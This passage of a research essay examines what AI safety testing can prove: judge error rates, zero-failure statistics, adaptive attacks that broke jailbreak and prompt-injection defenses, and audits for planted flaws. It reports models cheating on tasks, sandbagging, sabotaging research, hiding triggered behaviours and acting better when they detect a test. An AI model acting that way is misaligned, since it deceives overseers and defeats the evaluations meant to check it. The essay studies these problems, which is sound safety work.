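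A counterexample can also be reproducible without being an error in any useful sense. Robustness specifications require the label to stay the same after any small change, but a small change can make an untidy 0 look just as much like a 6. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on image classifiers and manually inspected every counterexample for one network on each of two datasets. They judged that 79 of 695 counterexamples (11%) for handwritten digits and 35 of 615 (6%) for small color photographs were not real errors, because the new label was a reasonable reading of the altered image.

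They also tried to automate this judgment by having other classifiers vote. A label counted as reasonable if roughly 30% of them chose it. For the digits, the vote identified 35 of the 79 disputed counterexamples. It also accepted the labels on 13 counterexamples that the researchers considered real errors.

The researchers then changed the specification to allow any label that the group considered reasonable for the original image. The share of disputed counterexamples fell to 3%, and the number of certified images rose from 294 to 307. Those 13 extra certificates depend on the group's judgment, because the new specification permits a real error if the group wrongly accepts a label.

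### Errors by chatbot judges

Chatbot tests produce far too many answers for people to read, so another language model usually judges which ones are harmful. Two evaluations from 2026 compared such judges with human labels:

| Evaluation | Answers with human labels | Harmful answers the judge missed | Harmless answers the judge flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark | 859 | 16.4% | 37.9% |
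| AI Security Leaderboard | 600 | 23.6% | 7.6% for chemical threats, under 3% for other topics |

The MLCommons figures come from Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They tuned their group of judges to miss few harmful answers, accepting more false alarms in exchange. The judges in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, rarely raised false alarms but missed more harmful answers, including a third of those about biology. The two studies used different questions and labels, so the table doesn't show which judges are better.

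Even within one study, an error rate may not carry over from the labeled sample to the full test. Suppose a share p of all answers is harmful. With the MLCommons error rates, the judges should flag a share of

0.836p + 0.379(1 − p).

This is at least 37.9% for every possible p. In the benchmark, the judges flagged only 18.65% of the answers to jailbreak prompts. Their error rates must have been different there, perhaps because the benchmark contained more plain refusals, which are easy to judge. So nobody can use the published rates to work out how many of the flagged answers were really harmful.

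The human labels have limits as well. Nine people labeled the first 40 answers and agreed closely on the final verdict (reliability 0.88). They agreed less on the two questions behind it, whether the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable (0.54) and whether it gives practical help (0.63). One person labeled each of the other 819 answers, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be labeling errors.

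Attacks make judging harder because they produce unusual text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on answers from four chatbots under several common attacks. One judge first flagged answers as harmful, and people then labeled 6,642 of the flagged answers. By the study's counts, 5,205 of these (78%) were harmless. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges averaged only slightly better than a coin flip.

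Some attacks make this worse by trying the same request thousands of times and keeping any answer that the judge flags. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 harmless answers is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰,

or more than 99.99%. An attack can then appear to succeed on almost every request without producing anything harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request, and multiplying the reported success rate by the share of flagged answers that people confirm as harmful. If an attack seems to succeed on half of all requests but people confirm only 40% of the flagged answers, the corrected rate is 20%.

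A judge can also pass a harmful answer just because its style is unusual. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of answers could raise the share of harmful ones a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. When they altered the answers specifically to deceive the judges, some judges passed every harmful one.

### Which errors people notice

People can check a reported violation by rerunning the input. A chatbot may answer differently the second time, but testers can save the original answer and have people read it.

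A false certificate includes nothing the user can rerun to expose the error. To detect it, the user needs either a proof with a checker or a violation that contradicts the certificate, and *SoundnessBench* shows that strong attacks can fail to find such a violation. Researchers found the error in auto_LiRPA only because they already knew where the violations were.

Harmful answers that a judge passes are also easy to overlook, since reviewers usually spend their time on the flagged ones. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labeled only flagged answers, because most of the others were refusals and labeling them would have used up the budget. The study therefore measures how often that judge raised a false alarm, but not how many harmful answers it passed.

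## Clean test runs: what zero failures in n trials shows

Suppose the judge makes no errors and a test run contains no failures. If the tester chose the inputs at random, the run puts a likely upper limit on how often the system fails, but it doesn't prove that the system never fails.

### The rule of three

Let p be the share of inputs on which the system fails, and suppose a tester draws n inputs at random, independently of each other. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability

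(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a chatbot gives harmful answers to 1 prompt in 10,000, a test of 5,000 prompts will produce no harmful answers 61% of the time. After release, the chatbot would give about 100 harmful answers per million prompts.

The tester doesn't know p but can work out which values would make a clean run unlikely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the failure rate were any higher, fewer than 5% of such runs would be clean, so this value is a 95% upper bound. Hanley and Lippman-Hand gave doctors this *rule of three* in 1983, in an article called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication, provided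 they have treated more than 30 patients. At 30 patients the rule gives 10%, and the exact formula gives 9.5%.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests for testing chatbots, has 520 prompts. A clean run on it gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, about 1 in 174. The true rate could be just below that or zero.

Turning this bound into a probability for p itself requires a *prior*, which states how likely each value of p was before the test. Statisticians have several priors for expressing ignorance, and these give different results when there are no failures. After 520 clean trials, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an expected failure rate of 1 in 522, while another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 1 in 1,042. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using a prior based on what people know about the system. It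 also warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire in later calculations.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the caution in these bounds accumulates when people combine several of them. Suppose a chatbot passes 300 tests in each of ten categories of harm. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate in each category is then about 1%, and adding the ten bounds gives about 10% for a user who sends one prompt of each kind. But the 95% bound on the total is only about 1%, because if the ten failure rates added up to 1%, the chatbot would pass all 3,000 tests only about 5% of the time.

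### How far a clean run should shift an opinion

A safety team often wants to know which of two failure rates is more likely. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a worrying rate p with an acceptable rate half as large. A clean run multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by

[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]ⁿ.

Kaur works at the research lab of APIsec, a security company, but anyone can reproduce the figures using only elementary probability.

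A clean run of 520 prompts favors a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of 13.7. Someone who started out undecided between the two should then be 93% confident in the lower rate. For 0.05% against 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3, and confidence rises from 50% to 56%. When failures are this rare, a clean run is likely at either rate, so it does little to separate them.

The table shows how many clean trials it takes to shift the odds by a given factor:

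| Higher of the two rates | Factor of 2 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The eight public test sets that Kaur examined have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. The larger ones can give strong evidence about failures that happen once in a hundred prompts, but even the largest gives only weak evidence about failures that happen once in a thousand. A clean run on any of them gives very little evidence about rarer failures. Kaur assumes that 100,000 trials is the most anyone could feasibly run, which rules out the whole last row, though cheaper models would raise that limit.

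The factor a developer needs depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, the developer should require a factor of 100.

Showing that one model is safer than another takes more prompts. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

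### When a clean run is stronger evidence than a failure

Suppose instead that exactly one of the 520 prompts produces a harmful answer. This multiplies the odds in favor of the *higher* rate by

2 × [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]⁵¹⁹.

The 2 is the ratio of the two rates, and the rest accounts for the 519 prompts that passed.

| Higher of the two rates | Clean run | Exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 times, toward the lower rate | 6.8 times, toward the lower rate |
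| 1 in 500 | 1.7 times, toward the lower rate | 1.2 times, toward the higher rate |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 times, toward the lower rate | 1.5 times, toward the higher rate |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 times, toward the lower rate | 1.95 times, toward the higher rate |

With 520 prompts, a clean run is stronger evidence than a single failure whenever the higher rate is above about 1.33 in 1,000. Kaur uses this result to argue that critics have gone too far in dismissing safety benchmarks. The result is less surprising than it sounds because above about 2.67 in 1,000, a single failure *also* favors the lower rate. At 1 in 100, for example, the higher rate predicts about five failures and the lower rate predicts between two and three, so a single failure fits the lower rate better. The clean run and the single failure favor different rates, with the clean run stronger, only when the higher rate is between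 1.33 and 2.67 in 1,000.

A single counterexample still refutes a universal claim, such as that a chatbot *never* gives usable instructions for a nerve agent. But one failure in 520 prompts is no reason to abandon the claim that the chatbot fails on fewer than 1 prompt in 200. The formula covers both cases. Its factor of 2 came from comparing a rate with half that rate. If the safer hypothesis is a rate of exactly zero, the factor becomes infinite, and one failure rules out that hypothesis.

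In practice, a reported failure may also be a false alarm. Kaur considers whether a model can produce a certain harmful output at all. If the testing procedure has a probability ε of reporting such an output by mistake, a report multiplies the odds that the model can produce it by at most 1/ε, or 100 when the false-alarm rate is 1%. A clean run hardly changes those odds, because a model that rarely produces the output would usually pass too.

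### Attack campaigns

A red-team expert may send a hundred prompts, each based on the answer to the previous one, so the formula for n independent trials does not apply to them. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial would need a fresh start, with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first.

Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one, perhaps because its judge flags harmless answers. After n independent campaigns have all failed, the odds that the model is acceptable are multiplied by

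[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)]ⁿ.

Kaur's illustrative numbers show how much depends on the difference between the two probabilities:

| Success against unsafe models (q₁) | Success against acceptable models (q₀) | Failed campaigns | Factor in favor of "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 9 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 7.6 |
| 90% | 90% | any number | 1 |

If the choice is between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a single failed campaign of the first kind provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed benchmark. Skilled attackers can therefore provide far more evidence than a longer list of prompts. But if an attack succeeds as often against acceptable models as against unacceptable ones, its failure provides no evidence, however high its success rate.

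Testers have to measure q₁ and q₀, which is difficult. Measuring q₁ requires a reference model known to have the dangerous behavior. Kaur notes that AI companies routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. The measured value may also be too high for the model under test, particularly if that model behaves better when it detects an evaluation. If q₁ were 30% instead of 90%, the factor in the first row would fall from 9 to 1.3. Overestimating q₁ is a real risk, since attackers have often broken defenses that had survived earlier testing.

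### Similar prompts and unfamiliar inputs

Fixed benchmarks don't consist of independent prompts either. Their authors often write many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing n by the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ measures how closely the results within a family agree, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for identical results. With 25 prompts per family and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts are worth only about 153 independent ones and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur cautions that putting the reduced number into the formula is only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

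Sampling several responses to one prompt raises the same problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, a chatbot from 2023, which says that 4 of 328 test prompts led to a response worse than a fixed refusal. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all. The report doesn't give the number of responses that failed, which could be anywhere from 4 to 20. Readers therefore can't calculate the failure rate per response, even though users see individual responses.

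A more serious problem is that users may send different kinds of prompts from the ones in the test. Suppose a chatbot is safe in English but not in Welsh. Testing it on more English prompts will keep lowering the rule-of-three bound on its failure rate in English, but its failure rate in Welsh could still be anything. To apply the bound to real use, the tester has to assume something about how the inputs in use relate to those in the test. For example, if no input is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the test, and the bound of 0.57% becomes 5.7%. This limit doesn't apply to an attacker, who can find one prompt that causes a failure and send only that prompt.

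Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the user queries. This confirms that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, as expected for collections of harmful requests. They might be much closer to what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

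### What engineers learned from testing aircraft software

Engineers faced the problem of testing for very rare failures long before chatbots existed. Some aircraft software must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. In 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software at this limit would fail once every 10 billion hours on average. Waiting for one failure would take, on average, more than a million years on one machine, or 114 years on 10,000 machines. By the rule of three, establishing this rate with 95% confidence would take a failure-free run about three times as long.

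Some engineers hoped to save time with reliability growth models, which track how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs and extrapolate the trend. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% to 0.08% of inputs over six bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years of testing.

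These figures assume that the software handles ten inputs per second. If a system received one input a month but each test took a tenth of a second, the testing would take 16 days. The limit therefore depends on how many inputs the system will face and how quickly testers can run them.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about testing. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they looked back on the debate and denied others' claims that they had set a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had made much longer tests possible, but longer tests make other doubts more important, such as whether the test setup and the judge are reliable. If there is a 1% chance that the judge can't recognize a certain kind of failure, no number of clean trials can remove that doubt.

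Littlewood and Strigini also separate evidence about a failure rate from evidence that software is perfect. Careful design and proofs that bugs are absent make it more likely that the software has no faults, but they don't show that its failure rate is below, say, one in a million. Confidence in perfection still needs evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

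### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Researchers have recently tried to estimate the probability of failures that random tests would almost never find. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) calls this *low probability estimation*. It tests methods for estimating how often random input makes language models of one, two and four layers choose a particular next token. The true probabilities, measured on about 4 billion random inputs, ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model. If a token's probability is 1 in 10 million, that many random inputs have only a 0.65% chance of producing it even once.

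Their most accurate methods used *importance sampling*. A tester draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. If the new distribution makes some input 1,000 times as likely, a hit on that input counts as a thousandth of a hit. The average is correct in the long run, but if the method finds no inputs that produce the output, its estimate is zero, even though the output may be possible.

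Wu and Hilton also tried methods that avoid this search. One splits the model's internal values for each input into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,536 real cases into more than 4 billion artificial ones. It assumes that the two parts vary independently, and it was less accurate than importance sampling. But Wu and Hilton expect methods of this kind to be useful where searching is infeasible. For example, nobody can feasibly find an input to a cryptographic hash function that produces a chosen output, but it is easy to estimate how often random inputs would produce it.

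Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested these methods on the same models. Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest outputs, while the recombination method's estimates were too high. They also found a weakness in the original comparison. It had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in real use.

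Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A probability of 1 in 100 million, for instance, is the product of eight steps that each have a probability of 1 in 10. The method starts with many sets of internal values, keeps those closest to producing the output, generates new ones near them and repeats. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered, and some were far too low because the method used the wrong frequency for extreme internal values. When Parulekar and Liu penalized underestimates heavily, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate, which is usually the safer error when the failure is dangerous.

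Those experiments involved tiny models and single tokens. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studied whole answers that five small chatbots gave to 313 harmful requests. These chatbots can answer the same prompt differently each time. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable answer to each request, a judge flagged the answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, the judge flagged at least one answer for 74% of the requests. Some of this increase may come from the judge's false alarms, which add up over so many attempts.

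To reduce the number of samples, Angell and colleagues altered each chatbot's internal numerical values to make it less likely to refuse, then reweighted its answers by importance sampling. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, but only with access to the model's weights. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) instead generates a chain of complete answers, accepting or rejecting each change so that the rare kind of answer appears more often.

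An estimate for one prompt may not apply to a close paraphrase. Angell and colleagues had another chatbot reword each request 25 times, without trying to make the request more likely to draw a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised the estimated probability that the chatbot Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%.

This variation between prompts matters because the worst prompts account for much of the risk. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a set of test prompts to try to predict how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger set. They estimate each test prompt's probability of producing a harmful output, then extrapolate from the ten highest. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by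 a third, and they assume it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

When Jones and colleagues tested dangerous chemical and biological requests, their forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes, about a third of the forecasts were too low. Most of these experiments measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions. The method also assumes that future prompts will come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model.

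## Failed attacks: what it shows when red teams find nothing

A failed attack is strong evidence of safety only if the attack would probably have succeeded against an unsafe system. Researchers have begun to measure how often attacks meet this condition.

### A violation in a narrow spike

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, and three ReLU units combined as

s(x) = ReLU(x − a + d) − 2 ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − d).

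This is 0 except within a distance d of the point a, where it rises to a peak of height d. Now let

f(x) = 0.25 − (0.5/d) s(x),

with a = 0.3 and d = 0.0002, and call an output safe if it is above 0. The output is 0.25 almost everywhere, but at x = 0.3 it drops to −0.25. The unsafe inputs lie between 0.2999 and 0.3001, which is 1 in 10,000 of the range.

A thousand random inputs miss the unsafe ones 90% of the time. Following the gradient hardly helps, because the output is flat everywhere except on a narrow spike, and where it is flat the attack has no direction to move in. The attack has to start within 0.0002 of the peak, which a random start does only once in 5,000 tries, so a thousand random starts still miss 82% of the time.

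If we change the 0.5 to 0.2, the lowest output becomes 0.05 and the network is safe. An attack that misses the spike gives the same result for both networks.

Bound propagation alone can't distinguish the two networks either. The best linear lower bounds are about −2,275 for the unsafe network and −910 for the safe one, so both verdicts are "unknown". Splitting once, at the point where the middle unit switches on, makes both bounds exact. The safe network's bound rises to 0.05, which proves it safe. The unsafe network's bound is −0.25, at x = 0.3, and running the network there confirms the violation. The triangle relaxation is already lowest at x = 0.3 before the split, so a verifier that tries that input would find the violation without splitting. The spike's narrowness doesn't hide it from a verifier, because the verifier works from the weights.

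Nobody can yet do this for a whole chatbot, so developers rely on attacks and need to know how often attacks miss.

### Defenses that later failed

Some of the evidence comes from defenses that survived their designers' attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers regularly broke published defenses for image classifiers with variants of simple, known attacks. It cites Athalye and colleagues (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020), among others.

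Nasr and colleagues then found the same problem in language models. They studied 12 defenses against *jailbreaks*, in which a user tries to make a chatbot break its rules, and *prompt injections*, in which someone plants instructions in text that the model will read. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks that the researchers adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two defenses, a standard set of fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adapted attacks succeeded more than 95%. The researchers checked the attacks by hand, so faulty scoring doesn't explain the difference.

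More recent tests have had similar results. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues got past all eight prompt-injection defenses they tried in 2025, with success rates above 50%. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) attacked two agents that operate websites for a user, each with about ten different defenses. Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average. Many of the defenses did badly even against fixed attacks, but one, SnapGuard, looked fairly strong against them. Adaptive attacks raised the success rate against SnapGuard from 15.9% to 80.6% on one agent and from 24.3% to 78.3% on the other.

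*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much a red team's result can depend on when testing stops. It used an automated attacker that learned from its failures, and made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defense configurations. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked all their secrets within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer, so a ten-round test would have ended with at least one of its secrets intact.

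One defense did hold, a filter in ordinary program code that checked each response before the user saw it. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. That doesn't prove the filter is secure either, but developers can inspect a filter of this kind and may be able to prove what it blocks.

None of these studies shows what share of all defenses would fail against a better attack, because the researchers didn't choose defenses at random and failed attempts to break one may never be published. The studies do show that many of the original attacks were poor tests. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time against a defense that a better attack beats 95% of the time, it would have given almost the same result against a perfect defense.

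A failed automated attack is weaker evidence of safety for a chatbot than for an image classifier. Simple programs attack image classifiers better than any person can, but Nasr and colleagues report that skilled people routinely outperform automated attacks on language models. In a contest with more than 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario, including those where fixed attacks had always failed.

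### Searching for planted flaws

An auditing exercise measures how often a search misses a flaw. One team trains a flaw into a model, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, July 2025) tested an AI agent that questions a model in hundreds of parallel conversations. The agent uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviors.

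Later exercises were harder. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An investigating agent made ten guesses about each model, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

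The agent's success varied widely between flaws. When it chatted with the models, it found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. Models that learned their flaw from written descriptions were also easier to audit than models that learned it from example conversations. For the type of model that was hardest to audit, most of the additional tools made the agent less successful.

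In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) gave small models a hidden preference for either owls or the soft drink Fanta. The preference appeared only when a conversation reached that topic. They ran two auditing agents, Petri and the one from *AuditBench*, for 30 sessions on each model.

The table uses the formula for failed campaigns to convert these detection rates into factors that measure how strongly a failed campaign supports the absence of a flaw. The calculation assumes there are no false alarms; any false alarms would make the factors smaller.

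| Search | Planted flaws found | Largest factor from one failed search |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agent, 2025 | 70% | 3.3 |
| *AuditBench*, best tool | 58.0% | 2.4 |
| *AuditBench*, chat only | 35.5% | 1.6 |
| *AuditBench*, hardest models, average of all tools | 22.2% | 1.3 |
| *Distill to Detect*, Petri | 33% to 37% | 1.5 to 1.6 |
| *Distill to Detect*, *AuditBench* agent | 13% to 17% | 1.1 to 1.2 |

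A factor of 1.6 would take someone who was undecided to about 61% confidence that the flaw is absent.

False alarms can be a serious problem. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute exercise on *sandbagging*, in which a model hides its abilities by doing badly on tests. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three harmless ones, and gave some of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. After 160 hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three harmless models. Another 80 hours with permission to train the models exposed the missed sandbagger, but the auditors still classified only two models correctly. Taylor and colleagues don't estimate a general error rate from so few models.

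*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error. The auditors searched records of research projects for flaws instead of questioning a model. One researcher carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions designed to reach a wrong conclusion. Each of the 25 auditors had 90 minutes per record, AI assistance and permission to rerun experiments. They fully identified a planted flaw in only 17% of the cases where they could have. Claude Fable 5.1, a recent Anthropic model, identified 32% without running any experiments.

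At one threshold of suspicion, the auditors flagged 51% of the sabotaged records and 31% of the honest ones. By the formula for failed campaigns, an auditor's failure to flag a record should therefore multiply the odds that it is honest by 0.69/0.49, or about 1.4. Adding auditors helps less than the formula for independent campaigns suggests, because they tend to miss the same things. Three to six people examined each record, yet for 16 of the 33 planted flaws, nobody found even part of the flaw.

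A failed search can also provide no evidence that a model is safe. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. They also trained five models without this hidden behavior, and tried ten standard attacks on all ten models. The attacks drew out the bad behavior from both groups at indistinguishable rates, so the results didn't indicate which models had the hidden behavior.

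### Access, time and skill

Kane and colleagues could separate the two groups once they had more access. They trained each model on open examples of the bad behavior, adjusting only a small share of the parameters they would normally train. The models that already had the behavior learned it faster. An auditor using this test needs a rough guess at the behavior but doesn't have to find the situation that triggers it. Kane and colleagues haven't yet compared the test with other methods in a realistic audit.

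Training access also helped in the sandbagging exercise. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance. It sometimes also improved the harmless models, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it.

More time should help auditors, but Shenoy and colleagues found only weak evidence that it does. After 30 minutes, auditors rated a sabotaged record as more suspicious than an honest one 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. After 90 minutes they did so 59% of the time, but the improvement could be due to chance. Red teams usually have a deadline, while attackers can keep trying for as long as a system is in use.

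Testers also miss problems they don't know how to look for. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) reports that most red teaming is in English and that many company testers know little about law, ethics or other cultures. It also criticizes red teams for focusing on the model and neglecting the software, users and organizations around it. For example, a model that refuses every harmful request in a chat window may still do damage when connected to a company's email system.

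### Models that recognize a test

A red team's results may not carry over to real use if the model can tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real conversations. If one transcript of each kind were picked at random, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model did best among that company's models.

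A model that recognizes a test doesn't necessarily act differently. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice describes a programming task in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time. After peralice added one line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior, it cheated only 7% of the time. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls them tentative.

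The evidence from robot control is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its written reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. But the study found no systematic effect of this suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulated test where the correct response might be to refuse, then carried out the unsafe instruction anyway.

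OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, where six models behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose substantially improved its results, and telling it a false purpose made them worse. So what a model thinks a test is for may matter more than whether it knows it is being tested.

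Developers have measured how often models recognize tests more than how that recognition affects behavior. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema notes that 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 showed signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behavior had changed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that refused to assess one model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. Counting such remarks can understate how often models recognize tests, because a model may recognize one without writing that it has.

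A model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test is like the network with the spike, except that its unsafe region contains the inputs that don't look like tests. More attacks that the model recognizes as tests won't reach that region.

### When success rates can be compared

Developers often cite a fall in the attack success rate as evidence that a system has become safer. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons make sense only if both rates accurately measure the same quantity.

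Comparisons between attacks often give them different numbers of attempts. One study reported that its new attack succeeded on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for an older one. But the new attack had 392 attempts at each request, while the older attack was judged on a single final answer. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated plain harmful requests to an older chatbot, Llama 2, up to 50 times each, with its randomness turned up. This succeeded on 83% of requests, close to the 88% that another study reported for its best attack, though the two studies used different judges.

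Both ways of counting are valid. Success within many attempts describes the risk from a persistent attacker, while success per attempt is closer to what an ordinary user would see. For the broken defenses, a rise from 1% to 95% likewise shows that a determined attacker can get through, but it doesn't mean that ordinary attacks now succeed 95 times as often.

The requests also have to be harmful. One set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the set's ten prompts about political activities clearly broke the rules it was meant to test. A chatbot that answers such prompts gets a high attack success rate without doing anything unsafe.

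A judge's errors can distort a comparison between two systems even when it is equally accurate on both. Suppose attacks really succeed half the time against each of two chatbots, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. If it misses more harmful answers from the first chatbot and flags more harmless ones from the second, the measured success rates could be 46% and 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the judge's error rates separately for each system and each type of attack.

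These problems don't affect a red team whose aim is to find examples of violations, not to measure how often they occur.

### What a strong search can establish

Red teams can test the deployed system, including its filters and connections to other software, and find kinds of failure that nobody had thought to specify.

If a search has found known flaws, finding nothing in a later search is some evidence that such flaws are absent. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two that had no such training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who had two hours to examine the results identified all five models correctly.

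The agent's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost that evidence when it summarized thousands of them. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. An automated red team may therefore report finding nothing because it summarized its results poorly, even when its attacks succeeded.

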